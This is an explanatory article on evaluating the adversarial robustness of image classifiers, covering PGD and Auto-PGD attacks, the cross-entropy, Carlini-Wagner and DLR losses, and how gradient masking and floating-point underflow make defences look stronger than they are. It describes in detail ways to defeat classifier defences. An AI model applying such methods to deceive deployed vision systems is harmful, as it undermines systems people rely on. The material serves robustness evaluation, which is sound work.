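# Cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner and difference-of-logits-ratio losses combined in PGD attacks, and what they reveal about gradient masking

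## How a gradient attack measures the robustness of an image classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that uses a picture's pixel values to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier can score well on ordinary test pictures and still fail on pictures that someone has deliberately altered slightly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such pictures adversarial examples. They started with photographs that the network AlexNet classified correctly and searched for small changes that raised its error. The altered photographs looked the same to a person, but AlexNet classified them as ostriches. Random changes do much less harm. In their tests on handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but none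 after far smaller changes found by the search.

A classifier's robustness is its ability to label an image correctly even after the worst small change to its pixels, so evaluators measure it by searching for that change. They usually use a gradient attack, which computes how a score called the loss responds to each pixel value, shifts the pixels to raise the loss, and repeats. Most evaluators use one of three losses: cross-entropy (CE), the Carlini-Wagner margin (CW) or the difference of logits ratio (DLR). An attack that succeeds against one classifier with a given loss can miss harmful changes when used on another, which then looks more robust than it is.

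### The allowed region

An evaluator first has to fix what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this the threat model and ask that it cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the evaluations discussed here the goal is usually any wrong class at all. The attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights and its defence, and can therefore compute gradients (the "white-box" setting). The capability is a limit on how far the attacker may move from the original image x:

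$$S(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^d : \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \,\}$$

Here d is the number of pixel values, each scaled between 0 and 1, and ε is the budget. With p = ∞, the norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may shift every value by up to ε. With p = 2, the norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard of robust models, adopted the budgets that most papers use. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, these are 8/255 for l∞ and 0.5 for l2. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the l∞ budget is 4/255. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an l∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move every value up or down by as many as eight brightness levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an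 attacker who spreads the l2 budget of 0.5 evenly can move each one by only about 2.3 levels, but one who uses it all on a single value can shift that value by half the brightness range.

Researchers choose ε small enough that the true class should not change anywhere inside S(x). This region is a simplification, because a real attacker need not stay inside it. Carlini and colleagues defend the convention by arguing that a model that fails inside the region will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. However, a model that withstands attacks inside the region may still fail under those threats.

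### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can climb

For an input x, the classifier computes one raw score per class, the logits z_1, …, z_K, and picks the class with the highest. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 3, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. It keeps the order of the classes, so the logits and the probabilities give the same decision.

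Let y be the true class of x. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem as the maximisation of a 0-1 loss:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \; \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_i z_i(x') \neq y\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. The evaluator wants to know this value, but a gradient method cannot maximise it directly because it stays at 0 until the image crosses the decision boundary, where it jumps to 1. Its gradient at the original image is zero, so an attacker cannot use it to decide which pixels to change or in which direction. Attackers instead maximise a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that replaces the bracket.

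The three usual surrogates all take the logits and the true class. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

The CW loss uses the margin, the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the true class. It takes the margin of the runner-up class, the wrong class with the highest logit at the current point:

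$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced the DLR loss, which divides that margin by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit. With π as the ordering of the logits from highest to lowest:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

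Antoniou and colleagues print the DLR formula with a plus sign between the two logits in the numerator. This must be a mistake, because they describe DLR as a rescaled margin, and a margin is a difference. For the logits 3, 1 and 0, where the first class is the true one, CE is 0.17, CW is −2 and DLR is −0.67.

Replacing the 0-1 loss with a surrogate can weaken an attack. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the use of surrogates designed for training. Such a surrogate is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so a developer who makes it small enough also keeps the classification error low. An attacker maximizes the surrogate instead, which doesn't guarantee that the error will increase.

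In their ten-class example, the true class has probability 0.11 at point A, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each, so the classifier is barely right. At point B, the true class has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51, so the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy is 2.21 at A and 0.71 at B. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy will therefore choose A over the adversarial example at B, even if it solves the maximization perfectly.

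### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to maximise the surrogate loss L. Despite its name, the attack moves up the gradient. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the usual test of robustness. One run goes as follows.

1. Choose a starting point x⁽⁰⁾, either the original image or a random point in S(x).
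2. Compute the gradient g of L with respect to the pixel values at the current point. The network's weights stay fixed.
3. Take a step of size η uphill. Under an l∞ budget the step is η · sign(g), so every pixel value moves by exactly η, up or down. Under an l2 budget it is η · g/‖g‖₂.
4. Project the result back into S(x). For l∞ this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original and to the range from 0 to 1. For l2 it means shrinking a change that has grown too long.
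5. Return to step 2 until the budget of iterations runs out.

In one line, for l∞:

$$x^{(t+1)} = P_{S(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the region limits each pixel value separately. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the loss near x by a straight-line approximation, in which a change δ raises the loss by the sum of all g_i δ_i. Under this approximation, the loss rises most when every pixel value changes by its full limit in the direction of its gradient's sign. The gains add up over thousands of values, so changes too small to see can move a logit a long way. The paper's fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one such step of size ε. PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time, because the approximation is accurate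 only near the point where the gradient was computed.

Taking the sign also discards the size of the gradient. A pixel value with a gradient of one billionth moves as far as one with a gradient of 1, but a pixel value whose computed gradient is exactly zero does not move.

The surrogate loss only guides the search. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the algorithm in which the attacker checks every point along the way against the 0-1 loss and can stop at the first misclassification, whatever the value of the surrogate there.

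The loss surface has many peaks, and where a run ends depends on where it began. Evaluators therefore repeat the attack from several random starting points and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. On a network for handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy after one run of 40 steps and 90.4% after 20 such runs. The network had undergone adversarial training, the defence that most tested models use, in which the developer attacks the training images afresh throughout training and fits the weights to the altered images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem, in which the developer seeks weights that minimise the average of the highest loss an attacker can reach inside S(x).

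They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the loss peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar cross-entropy values. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. But they had compared only cross-entropy values, and maximizing a different surrogate loss could still find a misclassification elsewhere in the region.

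An untargeted attack, such as one using any of the three losses above, accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack picks one wrong class t and pushes the input towards it, for example by increasing the targeted loss z_t − z_y. Carlini and colleagues warn that trying each wrong class in turn sometimes finds adversarial examples that a single untargeted run misses, even though the untargeted task is easier in principle, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Gowal and colleagues therefore gave each restart of their attack its own target class.

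### Auto-PGD

In plain PGD, the evaluator chooses the step size, and a bad choice makes the attack weak. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so running many iterations does not guarantee a strong attack. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), sets the step size automatically, so the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations.

The first step has size 2ε. Under an l∞ budget, this is the full width of the allowed region, so any pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves to the edge of the region unless it reaches 0 or 1 first. Later updates use momentum. Each adds 0.75 of the proposed move and 0.25 of the previous move to the current point, and a second projection keeps the result inside the region.

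APGD can halve its step size only at fixed checkpoints. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and the longer early intervals leave room to explore. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the point with the highest surrogate loss so far.

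Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 models trained for l∞ robustness. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with the CE loss, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR. Researchers still use APGD routinely. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses it with CE and with DLR, along with one attack that needs no gradients.

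### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it classifies correctly at every point of the allowed region. Nobody can compute this for a network of realistic size. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators instead report, under the same name, the share of images still classified correctly after an attack.

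The two outcomes of an attack carry different weight. A success settles the matter for that image, since anyone can check that the altered image lies inside S(x) and that the classifier gets it wrong. A failure may mean that no adversarial example exists, or only that the search missed it. So

measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of images that are breakable but that the attack failed to break.

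The last term is never negative, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true value. If two attacks on the same model, using the same images and region, give different figures, the lower one is therefore closer to the true value.

The measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell as the attacks became stronger. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Gowal and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of the group's public CIFAR-10 model to 44.03% by changing the loss from one restart to the next. This lower figure is a tighter upper bound on the model's robust accuracy and does not mean that the model had become weaker. Certification methods can provide a lower bound, the share of images for which a proof rules out any adversarial example, but it is often far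 below the true value, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind.

The rule works only within one model. If a single attack leaves model A at 50% accuracy and model B at 55%, B may be more robust, or the attack may be less suited to B, which matters when ranking defences. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that includes APGD, on more than 50 published classifiers, the robust accuracy of 13 of them was more than ten percentage points lower than the original papers had reported.

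Leaderboard figures are also upper bounds on true robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 adversarially trained models that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%, and the most robust model reached 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. How far such a figure exceeds the true value depends on why the attack failed on the images counted as robust. If the attack used too few steps or restarts, more computation can fix the problem. Gradient masking, however, is a property of the model that makes gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist within the allowed region, and more steps along the same useless gradient may never find them.

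## Gradient masking and its different causes

An attack that misses an existing adversarial example reveals gradient masking only if the evaluator ran it properly and the model's gradients caused the miss. According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), a defence can make gradients less useful by accident, and the model often stays vulnerable to attacks that do not use gradients.

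*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Its simplest example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. The classifier's output stays constant until a different training image becomes the nearest, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Yet the classifier still misclassifies adversarial examples computed on a smoothed version of it.

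Their experiments also revealed a symptom of masking. They trained a substitute network to imitate the target's labels, ran the fast gradient sign method on the substitute, and tried the resulting images on the target. One target had been adversarially trained with a budget of 0.15. At an attack budget of 0.3, images computed from the target's own gradients fooled it 10.1% of the time, and images from the substitute fooled it 38.5% of the time. The substitute attack succeeded almost four times as often despite using less information about the target, so adversarial examples existed that the attack on the target's own gradients had missed. After training with a budget of 0.3, both attacks succeeded less than 1.5% of the time. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against larger changes blocks the substitute attack, but they tested only single-step attacks, which are weak by later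 standards.

### Masking, real robustness and a badly run attack

For some models, a certified lower bound on robust accuracy limits how much of the measured robustness could come from gradient masking. The most robust network for handwritten digits that Croce and Hein tested has a certified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Its accuracy under their AutoAttack ensemble was 93.96%, so masking can account for at most 0.64 percentage points of that figure.

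Some images survive an attack only because the evaluator ran it badly. Ten steps of size ε/1000 change each pixel value by at most a hundredth of the budget ε, and an attack that changes an image so little will fail on almost any network. Programming errors can also make an attack fail. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) found two previously unknown failures that affect many popular attack programs and past evaluations.

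The literature sometimes treats such errors as gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, discusses defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it. Attacks on these defences computed gradients through the cleaning steps incorrectly until a tool called DiffBreak fixed the computation. The review lists this under gradient masking, although the fix did not change the defence.

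### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the best-known classification of gradient masking. It reserves the term "obfuscated gradients" for a special case of masking in which the defence's design necessarily breaks the gradient, as distinct from networks that learn misleading gradients during training. The paper identifies three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

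Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains an operation that is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence as it was on the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). BPDA reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, from the 50% its developers had measured with their own attack.

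Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. One such defence resized and padded every ImageNet image at random, and its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. A gradient computed for one random choice may not work for the next, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many choices, which reduced the accuracy to 0%.

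Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds the image through many rounds of computation, so that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use during backpropagation. PixelDefend, which first cleans the image with a generative model, had a reported accuracy under attack of 46% on CIFAR-10. This fell to 9% when attackers used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the long cleaning step. Attackers can also use a change of variables to search only among images that the cleaning procedure would leave unchanged, so they never have to differentiate through it.

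The study covered nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when the defence was used without added adversarial training. They partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy. The other two defences both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed level.

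### What a change of loss can repair

This classification is a good guide to repairing the gradient of a particular defence, but a poor guide to choosing a loss. "Shattered" covers numerical instability, operations without a derivative, and even fully differentiable networks in which following the gradient does not maximise the loss. A new loss helps with some of these and not with others. The chain rule shows why:

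$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, \nabla_x z_i$$

Each vector ∇ₓz_i is the direction in pixel space that raises logit i fastest, and it depends only on the model. The loss determines the weights ∂L/∂z_i, so changing the loss at a given point combines the same K vectors in different proportions. This can help an attack whose weights had vanished or whose weighted sum led to a point where it stopped making progress, but not one whose vectors carry no information about the surrounding region.

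#### Numerical loss of the gradient

In numerical masking, the gradient is nonzero in exact arithmetic but becomes zero in floating point. This usually happens with the CE loss when a classifier is very confident, because the weights that the loss puts on the logit gradients become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Croce and Hein ran APGD on the same CIFAR-10 classifier with three losses and measured a robust accuracy of 78.9% with CE, 44.5% with DLR and about 40% with CW.

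*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a more recent case in networks that sort marks on ballot papers into two classes. These networks often give one class a probability of exactly 1. Attacks on two of the architectures ran into zero gradients, which the paper attributes to the limits of floating-point numbers. A modified DLR loss overcame the problem.

Changing the loss helps only if the rounding happens after the logits are computed. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that units inside a network can also saturate until their gradient rounds to zero. The vectors ∇ₓz_i are then wrong, and so is the gradient of any loss computed from the logits. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe a related fault in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, where a defence applied log(exp(y)) to its outputs.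 This operation does nothing mathematically, but it made the gradients unstable, and they broke the defence once they removed it.

#### Misdirection

In misdirection, the computed gradient is correct, but following it leads to a local maximum of the surrogate loss where the classifier is still right. Training can cause this unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) analyses networks trained against a one-step attack such as the fast gradient sign method. An ideal solution to such training can be either a robust network or one whose loss surface makes the one-step attack produce harmless images. The experiments showed signs of the second outcome, because even undefended networks easily classified the images that the attack produced on the trained networks.

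Here another loss often helps, because its local maxima lie elsewhere. Croce and Hein tested APGD on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a variant of adversarial training called bilateral adversarial training. The network kept 67.8% accuracy against APGD with CE, about 64% with CW and 36.6% with DLR. Rounding in the softmax cannot be the whole explanation, since CW does not use the softmax and did almost as badly as CE. DLR also missed some adversarial examples, as the full AutoAttack ensemble reduced the network's accuracy to 26.9%. A new surrogate loss has local maxima of its own, and the attack can still get stuck in them.

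#### Uninformative gradients

When a model is discontinuous or random, its gradient at one point may carry almost no information about nearby points. The clearest example is k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), a defence designed to have this property (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019, *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*). A k-WTA layer sets all but its k largest values to zero, whereas a usual network layer sets only the negative values to zero.

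Suppose k is 2 and a layer computes the values 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00. It passes on only the first two. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.02, the layer passes on the third value instead of the second. The next layer now receives a value of about 3 from a different unit, with different weights, so its output jumps. The gradient before the change doesn't reflect this jump, because the third unit was switched off.

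Xiao and colleagues proved that such switches occur throughout the input space of a wide layer, and that the wider the layer, the smaller the change that causes one. Let m be the number of inputs to a layer with random initial weights, γ the fraction of values it keeps, and β the squared distance between two input vectors relative to their size, ignoring any difference in scale alone. Once the layer's width is of the order of (m/γβ) · log(m/γβ), the two vectors almost certainly activate different sets of units. Xiao and colleagues argued that their method destroys gradients, whereas earlier defences only hid them, and that a BPDA attack would fail because the errors of any smooth approximation would build up from layer to layer.

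Croce and Hein attacked one of these networks on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 0.031. The network classified 79.3% of unaltered images correctly, and its developers had claimed 52.4% robust accuracy.

| Attack | Follows gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with CE, 5 starts | yes | 32.4% |
| APGD with CW, 5 starts | yes | 32.1% |
| APGD with DLR, 5 starts | yes | 31.3% |
| FAB | yes | 79.3% |
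| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | no | 20.4% |
| Square Attack, 10,000 queries, 10 starts | no | 8.0% (500 images) |

The three losses agreed to within about one percentage point, and all three left the accuracy far too high. PGD with fixed step sizes did slightly worse, leaving accuracy between 33.5% and 37.7% depending on the loss and the settings. The FAB attack, which looks for the nearest point on a linear approximation of the decision boundary, broke no images. Square Attack needs only the classifier's scores, because it changes the image at random and keeps the changes that improve its objective. The scores were evidently informative despite their uninformative gradients.

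The most successful PGD settings suggest the same thing. For each of the three losses, the best fixed-step version used no momentum and steps of 2ε, which can move a pixel value from one edge of the allowed region to the other. Croce and Hein describe PGD with such steps as an informed random search. On most other models, steps of this size did clearly worse than smaller ones.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the gap between the true logit and its nearest rival in a k-WTA network along a random direction. The gap stayed roughly flat, jumped, and stayed flat again, all within a change of 0.1% to the image. They then broke the defence without changing the loss, by averaging the CE gradient at each of 100 steps over 20,000 random points around the current image. Accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% for a k-WTA network with adversarial training, and from a claimed 13.1% to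 0% for one without it. Adversarial training alone would have given a more robust network. CE was therefore an adequate loss for attacking this defence once its gradient was averaged across more than one plateau.

Researchers still encounter defences of this kind. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress and restore an image before classifying it. For one compression method, the attack was about as strong when random noise replaced the method's gradient, which suggests that the real gradient had contributed little.

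### Logit pairing and the limits of the term

Researchers agree that the k-WTA network masks its gradients. It is less clear whether misdirection counts as masking, because the attacker has a correct gradient but ends up in the wrong place. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) treats one form of misdirection as a separate phenomenon that can inflate measured robustness "even when there are no obfuscated gradients". Under Goodfellow's broader definition, a gradient is masked if it is too small, is too noisy or points in the wrong direction, or if the curvature of the loss makes it hard to follow. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) likewise defines masking only by whether the local gradient usefully aligns with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

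Both views can be tested on logit pairing. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) trained networks to give similar logits to an image and its attacked copy. Clean logit pairing, which takes less computation, pairs only unaltered images. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) trained such networks on handwritten digits and attacked them with PGD at a budget of 0.3, varying only the step size, the number of steps and the number of random starts.

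| PGD settings | Undefended | Clean logit pairing | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 0.01, 1 start | 0.0% | 62.4% | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| 200 steps of 0.2, 1 start | 0.0% | 29.1% | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 starts | 0.0% | 4.1% | 5.0% | 88.0% |

The two low-compute defences had made adversarial examples harder to find without making the images much safer. The attack on them can be described as under-run, since the gradient was accurate and more computation found the examples with the same loss, but extra computation mattered much less for the other two networks. The weakest settings were already enough to reduce the undefended network's accuracy to 0%, and 50,000 times as many gradient steps lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about seven points. Plots of the two defences' loss surfaces had many local maxima,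 and for some images only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a high loss. Mosbach and colleagues therefore called this a particular case of masked or obfuscated gradients.

Their reading is better because the cause lies in the model, even though the remedy is the same as for a badly run attack. It also fits Athalye and colleagues' principle that a model on which finding adversarial examples takes ten seconds is no more robust than one on which it takes one second. The narrower usage still has some justification, because nearly every network has some local maxima where an attack gets stuck, and if any of these counted as masking, the word would apply to almost every network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) avoids this problem by treating masking as a matter of degree.

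Adversarial logit pairing shows why gradient masking should be treated as a matter of degree. Kannan and colleagues reported that the method raised accuracy under targeted attack on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD on the released model for up to 1,000 steps instead of the default 20, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figures came from other, unreleased models. On CIFAR-10, however, Mosbach and colleagues could not break the method completely. Their strongest attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained with it from 23.6% to 10.7%, while a network trained half on ordinary and half on attacked images ended at 7.3%. Much of the 23.6% was an artefact of the weak attack. Some of the rest may be real robustness, though Mosbach and colleagues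 could not rule out that a distorted loss surface was still protecting the network.

The causes can also occur together. The loss surface of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence was so spiky that its evaluators thought plain gradient descent was unlikely to work. A smoother version of the surface still had a large local minimum that could trap the attack. For a defence like this, an evaluator needs a usable gradient before comparing losses can be informative.

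## Cross-entropy: why a confident classifier can hide its gradient

CE's gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. On a confident classifier, these weights can all become too small for the computer to store, and the computed gradient is then zero.

### A pull towards every wrong class

In the chain rule, CE gives each wrong class i the weight p_i and the true class the weight p_y − 1. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the true class's weight is minus the total probability of the wrong classes. Sharing it out among them gives

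$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each bracket is the gradient of one wrong class's margin, the direction in which that class gains fastest on the true one. CE therefore pulls the image towards every wrong class, weighted by probability. For the logits 3, 1 and 0, with the first class true, the weights are 0.114 and 0.042, so the runner-up gets 73% of the total weight. The two pulls reinforce each other if both wrong classes gain from the same pixel changes, but partly cancel if the classes need opposite changes, in which case the attack may end at an image that the model assigns to neither.

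The weights depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant α preserves their order, so the classifier labels every image as before and has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the ratio between the weights of two wrong classes i and j becomes e^{α(z_i − z_j)}. In the example, α = 10 raises the runner-up's share from 73% to 99.995%, and α = 0.1 lowers it to 52.5%. In exact arithmetic, a large α turns the CE direction into that of the CW loss, which follows only the runner-up, and a small α turns it into a plain average over all wrong classes. The same CE attack can therefore give different robust accuracies for two classifiers that label every image the same way.

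With only two classes, scale makes no difference in exact arithmetic. The CE gradient has a single term, p_i(∇z_i − ∇z_y), and the CW gradient is the same expression without the positive factor p_i, which PGD removes when it takes the sign or divides by the length. APGD also behaves identically with either loss, because two-class CE equals log(1 + e^m), where m is the margin, and so rises exactly when the CW loss does. If CE and CW attacks on a two-class network start from the same points and give different results, the cause must be floating-point arithmetic.

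### Where single precision fails

Most attacks run in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits with about seven significant decimal digits. To avoid overflow, software usually subtracts the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating. If the classifier is right, the true class contributes e⁰ = 1 to the softmax sum, and the runner-up contributes e^{−Δ}, where Δ is the gap between their logits.

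Single-precision numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ apart, so the computer rounds 1 + e^{−Δ} to 1 once e^{−Δ} falls to half that spacing, at Δ = 24 ln 2, or about 16.6. The computed p_y is then exactly 1, and the true class's term in the gradient, (p_y − 1)∇z_y, disappears. The remaining gradient still leads the attack to raise the wrong logits, but no longer to lower the true one. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the runner-up's logit at a rate of 1 and the true logit at a rate of 2. The attack brightens the pixel because the remaining gradient is positive, even though this increases the true class's lead.

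The wrong classes' probabilities stay above zero at much larger gaps, because floating-point formats can store numbers very close to zero. The smallest positive single-precision number with full accuracy is 2⁻¹²⁶, which e^{−Δ} reaches at a gap of 87.3. Subnormal numbers, which have fewer significant digits, extend the range down to 2⁻¹⁴⁹, at a gap of 103.3. Some hardware and software settings replace them with zero, so the whole gradient vanishes at a gap between about 87 and 103, depending on the system.

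| Format | True-class term vanishes | e^{−Δ} becomes subnormal | e^{−Δ} reaches the smallest positive number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision (16 bits) | 7.6 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 16.6 | 87.3 | 103.3 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 36.7 | 708.4 | 744.4 |

These gaps assume a single rival class. With nine rivals that have equal logits, the true-class term can survive up to a gap of about 18.8 because the rivals' probabilities add up, but each rival's own term still underflows at the same gap as before. Individual pixels can lose their gradient at a slightly smaller gap than the table suggests, since backpropagation multiplies the tiny probabilities by the network's derivatives. Attacks with an l2 budget also divide the gradient by its length, and if the program computes that length by squaring each entry, the squares can underflow at roughly half the gap.

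An l∞ attack, by contrast, uses only the gradient's sign, so it fails abruptly. If the gradient is zero at the starting point, the image never changes, however many iterations the attack runs.

### Dividing the logits by a constant

A defence can cause saturation by making the logits large. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network with its logits divided by a constant called the temperature, then removes the division after training, which leaves the gaps between logits much wider than training required. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for a robustness-testing library, attacks such a network on three handwritten digits. After 200 PGD steps with CE at a budget of 0.3, the network still classified all three correctly. With the same settings and a loss based on the difference of logits, it got all three wrong. Adversarial examples computed with CE on the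 undistilled "teacher" network also fooled the distilled one every time, so CE had failed only because of the scale of the distilled network's logits.

Croce and Hein isolated the effect of scale on the CIFAR-10 network that had kept 78.9% accuracy against APGD with CE but only about 40% with CW. Atzmon and colleagues had trained this network in 2019 with a method called neural level sets, and it classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Croce and Hein divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, ran 100 iterations of ordinary PGD with CE on 1,000 test images at each scale, and recorded the robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries equal to zero. At the original scale, almost every entry was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy, although it changed none of the network's decisions.

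The network needed such large divisors because its logit gaps are so large. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) plots the gap between the two highest logits for several defended networks. For the neural level sets network, the plot extends to about 25,000, and most gaps exceed the underflow threshold of 103. Dividing by 1,000 reduces gaps of 5,000 and 25,000 to 5 and 25. Double precision would not have been enough, because it underflows at a gap of about 744.

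### Letting each image set the scale

A divisor of 1,000 suits that network but would weaken CE attacks on many others. For a network whose logits differ by less than 10, it would make the weights of all wrong classes almost equal. Yu and Xu therefore let the current logits set the scale at every step. They call their loss MIFPE, for "minimizing the impact of floating-point errors":

$$\mathrm{MIFPE}(z, y) = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{T}{\Delta}\, z,\; y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}$$

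Here π₁ and π₂ are the classes with the highest and second-highest logits. The program treats Δ as a constant when it differentiates, so the division changes the weights but adds no gradient of its own. With T = 1, the rescaled gap is always 1. For example, the logits (3, 1, 0) and (3,000, 1,000, 0) both become (1.5, 0.5, 0), which gives the true class a probability of 0.63, far from saturation.

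Yu and Xu compared the MIFPE loss with CE, CW and DLR in 100-iteration PGD attacks, and MIFPE left the lowest robust accuracy on every network they tested. Accuracy on the neural level sets network was 40.06% with MIFPE and 79.12% with CE. After a single step of the fast gradient sign method, it was 49.76% with MIFPE and 79.83% with CE. (The caption to this comparison names a different network, but the accuracies match the neural level sets one.) One step with rescaled logits thus lowered accuracy far more than 100 steps of CE without rescaling.

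Underflow explains the gain on that network, but not on every network. Yu and Xu also tested one trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its gaps stay below 10, so no part of its CE gradient vanishes in single precision, yet MIFPE lowered its robust accuracy from 55.21% to 53.22%. Yu and Xu attribute this to rounding errors, which make the gradient slightly inaccurate before anything underflows. They ran attacks with different values of the rescaled gap T, each held fixed throughout the attack, and the attack was strongest near T = 1. In a separate half-precision calculation for two classes, the relative error of the gradient was also smallest near T = 1.

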